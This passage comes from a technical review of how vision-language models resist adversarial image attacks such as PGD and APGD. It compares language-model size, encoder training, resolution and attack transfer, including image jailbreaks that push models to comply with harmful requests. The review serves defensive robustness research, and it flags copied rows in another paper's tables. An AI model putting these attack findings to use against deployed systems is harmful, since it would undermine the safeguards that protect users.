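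| VizWiz (%) | 39.9 / 41.2 | 35.2 / 36.5 | 22.7 / 23.6 | 9.3 / 7.5 |

The 13B model leads on every data set, both without an attack and under FGSM. Its lead is about the same size in both cases except on COCO, so the larger model is probably just better at the tasks. Under PGD, it leads on only two data sets.

On captions, the 7B model scores higher than the 13B model under PGD and APGD. Under APGD, though, both models score so low that their captions are nearly useless, and which one scores higher depends on the wording of the request. When the team put random characters before the request and tuned APGD to the whole prompt, the 13B model scored 30.3 on COCO and the 7B model 28.2.

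VQAv2 gives the strongest evidence for the larger model. Its 6.8-point lead under APGD exceeds the margin of error of about ±4 points for 1,000 questions. However, it already led by 5.4 points on unaltered images, and the two models lose nearly the same amount under attack (43.3 points for the 7B model and 41.8 for the 13B). The 7B model may also be unusually weak for its size. With the 224-pixel version of the encoder, the same 7B Vicuna scored 73.9% on unaltered VQAv2 images, 3.9 points more, although higher resolution normally helps.

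The lead on OK-VQA is less believable. The 13B model scored 23.1% under APGD but only 15.7% under PGD, which is supposed to be the weaker attack. APGD evidently missed many damaging images that PGD found. If we take the lower of the two scores for each model, both get 15.7%. The same adjustment reduces the larger model's lead on TextVQA from 2.4 points to 1.0.

The VQAv2 lead might also disappear under a stronger attack. Bhagwatkar's team did not use APGD-Ensemble, and Malik and colleagues report that models with no defence score near zero under attack. With scores that low, any lead would be very small.

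### Copied rows in the tables

The team repeated the experiment at 4/255 and 16/255, but most of their figures for the 13B model are copies of other rows. At 4/255, its FGSM scores match its scores on unaltered images to two decimal places on all six data sets. Its PGD and APGD scores are the same as the 7B model's, except for APGD on OK-VQA (21.30 instead of 22.86). At 16/255, the PGD and APGD rows again contain the 7B model's numbers, with the Flickr30k and OK-VQA values swapped between the two rows. The errors appear in both the preprint by Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024), *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, and the published version.

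The team concludes from these tables that models of different sizes are almost equally vulnerable to PGD and APGD, but the copied numbers made that conclusion almost inevitable.

The 8/255 table has no repeated rows, so it is still usable, subject to the doubts above. The scores on unaltered images and the 13B model's FGSM row at 16/255 are also usable. In that row, the 13B model leads on five of the six data sets. Its other scores at 4/255 and 16/255 are not usable.

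The missing 4/255 results would have provided a check on the 8/255 ones. Any perturbation that fits within 4/255 also fits within 8/255, so a thorough 8/255 attack can never leave a model with a higher score than a 4/255 attack does. Nobody can run this check on the 13B model, but it is possible for the team's comparison of different language models, where it changes the result.

### Size compared with the choice of language model

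That comparison covers five language models of about 7 billion parameters, all with the same encoder as above. On VQAv2 under APGD at 8/255, Mistral scored 42.6% and Vicuna 26.7%. The 16-point gap is more than twice the gap between the two sizes of Vicuna, and Mistral 7B beat Vicuna 13B by 9 points. Judging from these figures alone, the choice of language model seems to matter more than its size.

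The table gives the APGD scores at all three budgets, in the order 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255.

| Language model (7B) | VQAv2, unaltered | VQAv2, APGD | OK-VQA, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 76.5 | 38.7 / 42.6 / 32.4 | 15.4 / 22.4 / 9.1 |
| Mistral Instruct | 76.6 | 36.9 / 41.9 / 31.4 | 16.3 / 22.8 / 8.7 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 76.1 | 32.1 / 38.6 / 27.1 | 15.2 / 23.1 / 10.0 |
| Llama 2 | 76.7 | 76.4 / 40.7 / 28.0 | 60.7 / 23.2 / 9.4 |
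| Vicuna | 70.0 | 28.8 / 26.7 / 20.0 | 22.9 / 15.7 / 13.3 |

Mistral scored lower on VQAv2 at 4/255 than at 8/255, which should be impossible. Its true score at 8/255 is at most 38.7%, so its lead over Vicuna shrinks to 12 points, and it had more than half of that lead before any attack. On OK-VQA the lead vanishes. The limits for the two Mistral models and Llama 2 Chat lie between 15.2% and 16.3%, and Vicuna scored 15.7%. At 16/255 Vicuna is actually ahead on OK-VQA. (The base Llama 2 barely lost anything at 4/255, so either the attack failed or someone entered the wrong figures.)

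Vicuna seems weaker on VQAv2, since it comes last at every budget. Neither size nor architecture can explain why it does worse than Llama 2 there, because this version of Vicuna is Llama 2 with further training on conversations.

Caption scores can't be used to judge the robustness of the base Llama 2, because it writes so much that its CIDEr score is close to zero before any attack (7.0 on COCO and 3.4 on Flickr30k). Mistral and Vicuna can be compared. Under attack, Mistral's COCO score falls from 109.2 to 28.4 and Vicuna's falls from 119.0 to 12.5.

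### Do attacks destroy the image features?

Bhagwatkar's team suggests that the language model's size had no effect because the attack damages the features that come out of the vision encoder, and even a 13B language model may struggle to interpret them. If so, a larger language model cannot help much, and developers should work on the encoder instead.

One of the team's experiments counts against this explanation. Adding random characters before the captioning request, a change the attack was not designed for, restored most of the 7B model's score on COCO and raised the 13B model's score from 7.0 to 111.7, close to its 123.7 on unaltered images. The encoder does not receive the prompt, so the image features were the same with and without the added characters. They must still have contained most of the information needed for a good caption, and the attack had made them misleading for one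 particular prompt.

In the same experiment, the 13B model scored higher than the 7B model with every kind of added text, and on VQAv2 it also did better when the team reworded the questions. A larger language model may therefore be harder to fool when the attacker doesn't know the prompt. This is weak evidence, though, because the team tested only one model of each size.

An attacker can damage the features that a vision encoder produces. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, computed attacks on the vision encoder alone, pushing the features of the altered image as far as possible from those of the original. They tested four open models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a perturbation budget of about 13/255. A separate language model then judged whether each model's description of the altered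 image matched its description of the original. For every model, at least 93% of the descriptions did not match. For FastVLM, the largest at 7.8 billion parameters, 99.8% did not match, the same as for Granite-Vision, which has 3 billion.

This attack never used the language models, so it supports the team's explanation, at least for attacks aimed at the encoder. Zini and colleagues also point out that Qwen2.5-VL-72B has the same vision encoder as the 3B version they attacked, but they did not test the images on the 72B model.

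A more direct test of the explanation would be to make adversarial images for the 7B Vicuna model and show them to the 13B model, then do the reverse. Both models use the same frozen encoder, so they would start from identical features. If the attack has destroyed the information in those features, both models should fail about equally. If the other model still answers correctly, the features still contain the information, and the attack exploited something specific to one connector and language model. Researchers could also train a small classifier to recognise objects from the features of ordinary images, then check whether it still works on the features of attacked ones.

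### Attacks that don't carry over

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) ran an exchange of this kind on a large scale, but to study jailbreaks, which here are images that lead a model to comply with harmful requests. They used more than 40 open models, mostly from the Prismatic set, whose language models included Gemma at 2B and 7B and Llama 2 at 7B and 13B.

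Every adversarial image worked on the model it was made for, whatever that model's size. None worked on any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. Images made against eight models at once worked on those eight but no others. Images transferred partially only between near-copies, such as models that began with identical weights and shared some training data. On these near-copies, the score for harmful answers rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model the image was made for.

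These results also count against the idea that attacks work by wrecking the features. Two models with the same frozen encoder extract the same features from an image, yet the attack succeeded on only one of them. The team even found no transfer between two models that started from the same parts when only one had gone through LLaVA's separate first stage of connector training.

However, jailbreaks are much more likely than untargeted attacks to fail to transfer, because a jailbreak needs a particular kind of answer while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong one. The adversarial images in the REVAL benchmark did transfer to most models with the surrogate's encoder. Schaeffer and colleagues also didn't isolate the effect of size. Because their white-box attacks succeeded on every model they attacked, they could not have detected a moderate difference in robustness between a 7B and a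 13B model.

### What happens with text alone

Experiments on text-only language models can cover a much wider range of sizes. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) used the Pythia family of language models, which share the same training data and have similar architectures. They turned the models into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, then attacked them by adding ten tokens to the end of each text. Larger models tended to be more robust, but the effect was weak and noisy. Chance factors, such as the random seed or exactly when training stopped, could outweigh a twofold, and sometimes a tenfold, difference in size.

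A 13B language model is less than twice the size of a 7B one. If the robustness of vision-language models varies as much between training runs as between these two sizes, an experiment with one model of each size is unlikely to measure the effect of size.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) is a later and larger study by the same team. The version they presented at a conference in 2025 covers Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task of picking the longer of two words, size made no difference.

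Adversarial training gave much clearer results. Attack success on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation in total because each round takes more on a larger model. In the 2024 version, larger models also plateaued at higher robustness, though the researchers warned that the smaller ones had received far less computation. In the 2025 version, models of all sizes end up below 5% attack success, and larger models that start with an advantage keep it but do not increase it.

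Larger models also resisted an attack that was not used in their training better than smaller ones did. When Howe and colleagues moved the added tokens from the end of the text to 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens were at the start, adversarial training didn't reliably help models of any size.

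It isn't clear how much of this applies to images. In the text experiments the attack goes straight into the language model, whereas an image attack passes through the encoder first. Adversarial training in those experiments also changes the language model's own weights, but neither of the Vicuna models had any. The text results suggest that extra parameters help least without such training.

### Newer models

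Nobody seems to have repeated the Vicuna ablation with current models. The comparisons from 2025 and 2026 use finished models, attacks with other goals, or both, and they don't show that larger models resist attacks better.

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) is the closest match in attack type. It tests LLaVA-1.5-13B and an 8B version of Llama 3.2 Vision against untargeted PGD. The smaller model lost less accuracy on VQAv2, particularly at larger budgets, but it also scored lower on unaltered images and so had less accuracy to lose. The models also differ in their encoders and in how they pass image features to the language model.

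A transfer attack gives a cleaner comparison of model sizes within one family. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) used a small surrogate model to alter 5,000 image-caption pairs, then asked each target model whether the pairs matched. The best attack succeeded on 68.8% of pairs with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 70.6% with the 7B version. The other three attacks also gave gaps of less than 2 points, and one of them succeeded more often against the 3B model. All four attacks succeeded on at least 90% of pairs with LLaVA-Mistral-7B, which is from a different family. The two 7B models were therefore more than 20 points apart, a much larger gap than the one between the two Qwen sizes.

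Some attacks work better on larger models. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) reports success rates of 47.4% on Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 21.0% on the 7B version, with a large budget of 32/255. The attacker asks the target model to compare images and uses its answers as guidance, so the guidance is better when the model compares images well. Qwen2.5-VL-3B could not tell the candidates apart and chose whichever came first. The 7B model's lower figure may therefore reflect poor guidance more than resistance to altered pixels.

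BLIP-2 shows a similar pattern in *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025), where the researchers changed images to shift a model's judgement of whether they were authentic. The average shift was about 1.1 for the version with 6.7 billion parameters and 0.2 for the version with 2.7 billion. The researchers suspect that the larger model's richer features give a perturbation more ways to change the output. They didn't test this, and a model that gives much the same judgement for every image would also show a small shift.

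*Mind the Spike* (2026) provides the most recent figures, for Qwen3-VL at 4B, 8B and 32B. It tested attacks designed to make an unusually large activation inside the model appear or disappear. With perturbations of only 1/255 or 2/255, these attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time at all three sizes, but they hardly changed the answers. At 1/255, accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 72.0% to 70.4% for the 4B model and rose from 75.1% to 75.7% for the 32B model. The larger model's internal activations were as easy to manipulate as the smaller one's, but size could still make a difference against attacks on the answers themselves.

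## Does a larger vision encoder help, or does its training matter more?

A vision encoder's training matters much more than its size. With encoder size held constant, web-scale adversarial training of the encoder raised LLaVA's average caption score under a strong attack from 1.1 to 41.6. In the best comparisons of encoder size, larger encoders gained one to three points, and only when both encoders already had adversarial training.

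### Encoders of the same size

In June 2026 Malik and colleagues replaced the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B with several others in turn, repeating LLaVA's two training stages each time. They kept the encoder frozen and trained the language model with LoRA. They then ran white-box attacks on each model, using single APGD and the stronger APGD-Ensemble on 500 images from each of six data sets.

The table gives scores on unaltered images and then under the APGD-Ensemble attack at 8/255. The caption score is the average CIDEr for COCO and Flickr30k. The standard vision transformer (ViT) sizes, with approximate parameter counts, are base (90 million), large (300 million), huge (630 million) and giant (1 billion).

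| Encoder | Size | Adversarial training | Captions | OK-VQA (%) | TextVQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ViT-L | none | 100.3 / 1.1 | 56.3 / 0 | 42.9 / 0 |
| Sim-CLIP | ViT-L | brief, ImageNet | 85.6 / 11.2 | 53.0 / 12.8 | 24.9 / 4.7 |
| FARE | ViT-L | brief, ImageNet | 87.6 / 13.0 | 52.4 / 8.1 | 31.0 / 5.7 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | ViT-L | web-scale | 96.1 / 41.6 | 53.8 / 26.6 | 39.0 / 16.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | ViT-H | web-scale | 100.0 / 44.2 | 54.9 / 26.9 | 42.3 / 17.8 |
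| AdvXL-H | ViT-H | web-scale, then ImageNet | 82.9 / 32.9 | 51.2 / 23.0 | 21.0 / 8.1 |
| AdvXL-G | ViT-G | web-scale, then ImageNet | 85.7 / 34.4 | 52.0 / 25.1 | 22.6 / 9.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ViT-B | ImageNet only | 54.3 / 7.3 | 45.0 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 1.2 |

The four ViT-L encoders give the fairest comparison. With standard CLIP, LLaVA failed completely. With AdvXLCLIP-L, it kept over 40% of its caption score, and its average accuracy on the four question-answering sets was 25.9% instead of zero. On unaltered images, it scored about 4 points lower on captions and 3 points lower on questions than with standard CLIP.

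CLIP and AdvXLCLIP-L were also trained on different images, so adversarial training isn't the only difference between them. But changing the images alone seems to improve robustness very little. SigLIP was trained on another large web collection without adversarial training, and models that use it also collapsed when Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked them. Malik's team found the same ranking of encoders in OpenFlamingo, which has a different language model, with AdvXLCLIP-L beating both FARE and CLIP on every task.

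### Larger encoders with similar training

Replacing AdvXLCLIP-L with AdvXLCLIP-H raised the attacked caption score from 41.6 to 44.2. Accuracy rose by 0.3 points on OK-VQA and 1.3 on TextVQA, well within the margin of error of about ±5 points for 500 images.

Even this small gain may not come from size. The encoders belong to the AdvXL family, which Wang, Li and colleagues introduced in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024). In that paper, the best-trained ViT-L was trained on 2.56 billion samples, mostly from the web dataset LAION-400M. The best-trained ViT-H was trained on twice as many, from the newer and larger DataComp-1B, and used more than four times as much computation. If Malik's team used encoders from those runs, the larger one was trained on more data, and probably better data.

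AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G are easier to compare because they share the same data and training schedule. AdvXL-G, the larger encoder, scored 1.5 points higher on captions and 1.1 points higher on the four question-answering sets together, though it did slightly worse on VizWiz. Each encoder was trained only once, so these differences could be due to chance.

The table also includes two ViT-H encoders that differ only in their training. After web-scale pretraining, AdvXL-H, unlike AdvXLCLIP-H, went through a further stage of adversarial training on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. The extra stage lowered the attacked caption score from 44.2 to 32.9 and halved TextVQA accuracy on unaltered images, from 42.3% to 21.0%. The encoder probably lost some of its ability to read text in images, because sorting photographs into categories doesn't require it. The damage is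 large enough that AdvXLCLIP-L beats AdvXL-G, which has about three times as many parameters.

### FARE, Sim-CLIP and the constraint to resemble CLIP

The creators of FARE wanted an encoder that people could put into an existing model without retraining anything else. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, started from a copy of CLIP and trained it to minimise

L(x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², over all z within the perturbation budget of x

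where φ₀ is the original CLIP, φ the copy in training, x an ordinary image and z an attacked version of it. For each image, PGD looks for the change that moves the copy's features furthest from CLIP's features for the unaltered image, and training then pulls them back. If the loss reached zero, the new encoder would produce CLIP's usual features whether or not anyone had attacked the image, and a language model trained on CLIP could use them straight away.

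Schlarmann's team estimates that FARE training takes only about 0.2% as much compute as CLIP's original training. It passes through ImageNet twice, about 2.6 million images in all, with ten PGD steps for each. TeCoA, an older method, trains the encoder to name the right ImageNet category for an attacked image, without requiring it to keep CLIP's features. When the team put each encoder into LLaVA and attacked it at 4/255, FARE averaged 26.3 over two captioning and two question-answering sets, and TeCoA averaged 24.0. The gap was wider on unaltered images, at 65.0 against 55.2. LLaVA with ordinary CLIP scored 76.2 before the attack and 1.0 after.

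Sim-CLIP also trains a copy of CLIP on attacked ImageNet pictures while keeping its features close to the original's. Its attacked caption score in Malik's test was 11.2, against 13.0 for FARE. (Sim-CLIP's figures match those in the team's 2025 paper to two decimal places, while the figures for CLIP and FARE changed, so they may come from an earlier round of training.)

Malik and colleagues argue that both methods are limited because their encoders have to reproduce CLIP's fragile features, and so can't reorganise their representation of an image to make it harder to disturb. This is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of that constraint. AdvXLCLIP-L doesn't have to reproduce CLIP's features, but it also had around a thousand times as many training images, and much more varied ones. TeCoA doesn't have to reproduce them either, and with roughly as much training as FARE,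 it is no more robust. That suggests the amount and variety of data matter more, although TeCoA was at a disadvantage because nobody had retrained LLaVA to use its altered features.

Retraining the language model around FARE doesn't seem to improve robustness. When Malik's team updated all the language model's weights instead of using LoRA, the COCO score with FARE rose from 108.7 to 117.9 on unaltered images but fell from 48.6 to 46.7 under single APGD at 8/255. Testing the constraint itself would require training an encoder with FARE's loss on billions of web images.

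### Testing an encoder before building the model

Training a whole vision-language model for every candidate encoder is expensive, so Malik's team devised a cheaper check. They take a robust encoder φᵣ and learn a single matrix W that converts its features into CLIP's:

L(W) = the average over images x of 1 − cos(φ꜀(x), Wφᵣ(x))

where φ꜀ is ordinary CLIP. The loss is zero when the converted features point in the same direction as CLIP's for every image. (An appendix to the paper gives a version that uses squared distance instead, as the team did in 2025.) Both encoders stay frozen, so W can only rearrange information that the robust encoder already provides.

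CLIP has a matching text encoder, so the converted features can classify images without further training. The classifier compares an image's features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a fox" and picks the closest phrase. The team attacked these classifiers with ten PGD steps at 1/255. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G stayed accurate on a range of data sets, while encoders adversarially trained only on ImageNet did much worse. In the 2025 version of the test, Malik and colleagues found that two of the ImageNet-only encoders, ViT-B/16 and ResNet-101, fell below 60% on every data set.

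The check correctly predicted that ViT-B/16 would do poorly. Inside LLaVA it scored 54.3 on unaltered captions, the lowest of any encoder, and 7.3 under APGD-Ensemble, which is below FARE. The team concludes that adversarial pretraining has to involve both images and text, and that scaling up image-only training isn't enough. But ViT-B/16 is the smallest encoder in the comparison and had by far the least varied training data of those trained from scratch, so its results don't show how a ViT-H adversarially trained on a billion images without captions would perform. Only a few of the checked encoders have also been tested with full LLaVA training, so it is unknown how well the check ranks encoders that are closer in quality.

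### How adversarial training scales

The AdvXL paper gives the clearest evidence on how model size and data together affect robustness, although it tests image classifiers rather than vision-language models. Wang and colleagues reduced the compute needed for large-scale adversarial training by doing most of it on small images with weak attacks of one or two PGD steps, followed by a short final stage with 224-pixel images and three steps. For web images, which have captions instead of category labels, the attack alters an image to make it match the wrong caption, and the encoder learns to match it to the right one.

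The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, with attacks of 20 PGD steps at 4/255. Computation is relative to the first row. Every model also trained on the basic ImageNet set.

| Encoder | Largest data set | Samples in first stage | Computation | Unaltered (%) | Attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1.3M images | 256M | 1 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet, 1.3M images | 256M | 3 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
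| ViT-H | ImageNet, 1.3M images | 256M | 11 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K, 13M images | 256M | 3 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K, 13M images | 789M | 7 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K, 13M images | 789M | 16 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56B | 18 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12B | 77 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

On the basic ImageNet set, replacing ViT-L with ViT-H more than tripled the computation and raised the score under attack by 0.2 points. On a set ten times as large, the same replacement raised it by 2.2 points. Testing only on the smaller set would therefore have understated the benefit of the larger encoder.

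A larger dataset helped even when the encoder and the number of samples seen in training stayed the same. Training ViT-L on the larger ImageNet set added 1.4 points, and training it longer on that set added another 2.2. The resulting model reached 58.3%, which is 3.4 points higher than the ViT-H trained on the basic set, and used about 40% less computation.

Beyond ViT-H, the gains from size look small. With the same web data and schedule, ViT-H scored 69.8% and the giant encoder 71.0% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The previous record was 59.6%. Malik's comparison of the same two sizes inside LLaVA also found the giant encoder only slightly ahead.

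Later work trained longer and against larger perturbations. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a ViT-H called ΔCLIP from scratch on DataComp-1B, with a final stage at 336 pixels and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. In LLaVA, ΔCLIP scored 76.4 on COCO under a strong attack at 8/255, while FARE scored 30.4. On unaltered images, ΔCLIP scored 120.1, almost the same as ordinary CLIP's 121.7.

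ΔCLIP is larger than FARE, so part of its advantage could come from size, but the advantage varies greatly with the subject of the images. As a classifier under attack at 4/255, ΔCLIP scored 60.0% on ImageNet and FARE 35.4%. On a collection of car models, the scores were 88.0% and 12.7%. A larger encoder should help on both, but the much bigger gap on cars fits Wang and colleagues' explanation that brief training on ImageNet gives an encoder robustness that is too closely tied to ImageNet's pictures. On satellite photographs, however, ΔCLIP did worse than FARE, scoring 5.0% to FARE's 11.1%.

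ΔCLIP's score can't be compared directly with the 57.2 that AdvXLCLIP-H scored on COCO in Malik's test, even though the two models are the same size, because the tests aren't equally hard. FARE scored 17.9 in Malik's test and 30.4 in this one.

### A study in which size mattered more than data

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with all this. They tested 36 vision models with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters, trained on anything from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Two separate fits gave

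attack success = 141.18 − 13.39 log₁₀(parameters)

attack success = 55.53 − 3.16 log₁₀(training images)

with attack success as a percentage of the images that the model first classified correctly. Ten times the parameters thus cut attack success by 13.4 percentage points on average, and ten times the data cut it by 3.2. Large models usually train on large data sets, so the team also fitted both factors together. The effect of parameters barely changed, at 12.5 points, but the effect of data fell to 0.5.

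The "attacks" in this study are mostly what other papers call common corruptions. They include random shifts in colour and brightness, semi-transparent geometric patterns, objects pasted into the picture, blur, noise, and drawings or sculptures of the object in place of photographs. None uses gradients, and Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient attacks to future work. Almost none of the 36 models had adversarial training, whereas the AdvXL results are about how much adversarial training data helps.

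The size effect is also hard to attribute to the vision encoder. The parameter counts for the CLIP models include their text encoders, and the largest model, PaliGemma, is itself a vision-language model whose parameters are mostly in its language model. The 36 models also differ in architecture and data quality. DINOv2, an encoder trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3% for its largest version. The team takes this as a sign that data quality matters more than quantity.

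### Encoder type and resolution without adversarial training

Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared four ordinary encoders at 224 pixels, each in a model with Vicuna 7B, and DINOv2 did far worse under gradient attacks. The scores below are for unaltered images and for images attacked with APGD at 8/255.

| Encoder | COCO (CIDEr) | OK-VQA (%) | VQAv2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 118.7 / 7.3 | 60.9 / 10.4 | 74.5 / 30.4 |
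| CLIP | 116.4 / 6.3 | 59.5 / 10.1 | 73.9 / 27.6 |
| ImageNet ViT-L | 101.6 / 2.7 | 56.3 / 7.6 | 68.4 / 20.8 |
| DINOv2 | 104.8 / 2.1 | 57.0 / 7.2 | 64.8 / 22.5 |

SigLIP's encoder is the largest of the four, at about 400 million parameters, and it scores highest in every column. But under attack, its lead over CLIP on VQAv2 is 2.8 points, within the margin of error, and the model can't write a useful caption with any of the four encoders. The team suggests that CLIP and SigLIP do better because they were trained on a wider range of images. They also do better on unaltered images, so they may simply be better encoders for these tasks.

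Resolution made little difference. Moving CLIP from 224 to 336 pixels raised the score under APGD on five of the six data sets and lowered it slightly on VQAv2. The gain was 5.6 points on OK-VQA and less than 4 on the other question-answering sets that improved. With SigLIP, going from 224 to 384 pixels raised three scores and lowered three. All of these changes were much smaller than the effect of adversarial training.

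### Two encoders are about as weak as the weaker one

Some models send each image through two encoders and give both sets of features to the language model. This might be safer, because an attacker would have to fool both encoders. Bhagwatkar's team tested this by pairing DINOv2 with CLIP. In one condition, they gave the perturbed image only to DINOv2 and the original to CLIP. A real attacker couldn't do this, but it shows how much protection an intact second encoder offers.

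It offered almost no adversarial robustness. The COCO score fell from 113.8 to 6.0 under APGD, and to 6.2 when both encoders received the perturbed image. The VQAv2 scores in these two settings were 30.3% and 29.9%.

DINOv2 paired with SigLIP did better, but its COCO score still fell from 125.9 to 25.2 when only DINOv2 received the perturbed image and to 24.2 when both did. The 24.2 overstates the pair's robustness, because ordinary PGD lowered the score to 19.2 in the same condition. This pair may be somewhat harder to break than the other.

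In a stricter test, Malik and colleagues paired ordinary CLIP with AdvXL-G. Under single APGD at 8/255, LLaVA scored 8.4 on COCO with CLIP alone, 75.6 with AdvXL-G alone, and 10.9 with both. With AdvXL-G and FARE together it scored 49.3, close to the 46.7 it scored with FARE alone. Adding a robust encoder therefore does little good if the model still uses the fragile one.

### Where the damage occurs

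Transfer experiments suggest that attacks do their damage in the encoder rather than by exploiting something particular to the language model. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA use the same CLIP encoder but different language models and different ways of connecting the two. Schlarmann and colleagues made adversarial images at 4/255 for each model and tested them on the other. Images made for OpenFlamingo lowered LLaVA's COCO score from 115.5 to 25.5, and images made for LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's from 79.7 to 8.3. When they replaced the target model's encoder with FARE, the same images did almost no harm.

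Malik's team instead kept Vicuna as the language model and changed the encoder. Images that lowered the COCO score of the CLIP version of LLaVA to 2.0 left the FARE version at 114.1 and the AdvXL-H version at 108.4. But at 8/255, images made for the FARE version lowered the CLIP version's score to 44.9, which makes sense because FARE began as a copy of CLIP. So whether these untargeted attacks transfer depends on the encoder, which was not the case for the jailbreak images that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

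Malik's team found the attack's damage in the image features, which they measured after the connector, just before the features enter the language model. In the test described earlier, adding noise raised the cosine similarity between the features of attacked and original images from 0.53 to 0.71. The noise also moved the features of attacked images much further than those of ordinary images, as though the attack had pushed them into an unstable position. In a version of LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L and further adversarial training, the similarity was about 0.95 before noise was added, and the noise hardly changed it.

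The attack doesn't necessarily erase what the encoder found in the image. The model answered many questions correctly with a similarity of only 0.71. In the two-encoder experiment, the model failed even though CLIP's features were completely intact. The altered features seem to mislead the language model even when it also has correct information.

The noise measurements were made on images from attackers who didn't fully account for the noise. A fully adaptive attacker can defeat the noise defence, so some harmful changes must survive the noise. The measured instability may therefore be a property of the images that standard attacks find, and not of every image that can fool the model.

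## Does training more parts of the model in ordinary training change its robustness?

There is little sign that training the vision encoder along with the other parts affects robustness when all the training images are ordinary ones. It could easily do so, because every image attack passes through the encoder. B-AVIBench, a comparison of 14 open models, reports that a model with a trained encoder is harder to attack, but the two most similar models in its tables have almost the same scores.

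### Performance on unaltered images

Researchers disagree even about whether training the encoder improves ordinary performance. Karamcheti and colleagues tested this on a LLaVA-style model with twelve benchmarks. Training the encoder along with the rest of the model made performance worse on almost all of them, with or without LLaVA's separate first stage, and the drop is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). Performance fell most on object-locating tests such as RefCOCO. The team suggests that the training data may have been too small or too uniform, or that learning to produce text may do little to preserve fine visual detail in the encoder. They also point out that Fuyu-8B, whose developers trained the whole model together, works well.

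Later experiments on models that produce text found smaller effects or that freezing is better. *Circle-RoPE* (2025) reports that unfreezing the encoder of a 3B model raised two benchmark scores by 1 to 2 points and lowered two others by about 1. *Semi-off-policy Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language Slow-Thinking Reasoning* (2025) found that two 38B InternVL models had better average scores when the encoder stayed frozen. *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Qwen3-VL-8B, using three random seeds. Both methods improved the model, but LoRA improved it more on captioning, question answering and reasoning.

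*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a small Google model with a different purpose, which is to turn text, images and sound into vectors for searching. Training the encoder instead of freezing it helped a lot, raising the model's overall score on a collection of image, video and document tasks from 48.2 to 52.3. The gain was nearly 6 points on images but less than 2 on documents.

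Vision-language-action models, which control robots, are vision-language models that developers have adapted to output movements instead of text. *VLM4VLA* (2026) reports that freezing the encoder of a robot model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered its score on Simpler, a set of simulated tasks, from 46.75 to 25.5. Freezing the word embeddings (the vectors that represent words) made no noticeable difference, so which parameters a developer trains matters more than how many. The suggested reason for the drop is that the encoder had not learned to handle the kinds of scenes a robot works in.

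Training the encoder therefore seems to help when the new task needs features the encoder lacks, and to do harm when the encoder is already good enough and the new data is narrow. This is only a rough pattern, since the experiments differ in many other ways.

### Why better features may be just as fragile

An encoder can become more useful on ordinary images without becoming harder to attack. For a small perturbation budget ε, the most that an attacker can raise the loss is roughly

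ε × Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

where the sum covers every pixel value xᵢ, and each term is the steepness of the loss in that direction. Ordinary training lowers the loss L on the training images, but it puts no direct pressure on the steepness.

Suppose changing one pixel value by one level changes the loss by only 0.000001 on average. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can move each of the 338,688 values in a 336 × 336 image by 8 levels in the direction that raises the loss. The loss rises by about 2.7, which makes the right answer about 15 times less likely. To prevent this, training would have to flatten the loss in hundreds of thousands of directions, and training on ordinary images does little to reward that.

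The developers of Qwen2.5-VL trained its encoder together with the other parts of the model, but when Zini and colleagues attacked the encoder of the 3B version, they still spoiled nearly all of the model's descriptions.

Training the encoder could still help against an attacker who doesn't have the model. The trained encoder would no longer match the public one, so adversarial images made on the public version might work less well against it. The size of this effect would depend on how much training changed the encoder.

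### How B-AVIBench scores robustness

In *B-AVIBench*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2024) looked for links between models' robustness and how developers had built and trained them. (This is a different team from the one behind REVAL.) They produced about 316,000 altered inputs from 2,550 questions and other instructions about images, covering ten tasks from counting objects to reading text.

| Test | Altered inputs | Robustness score |
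|---|---|---|
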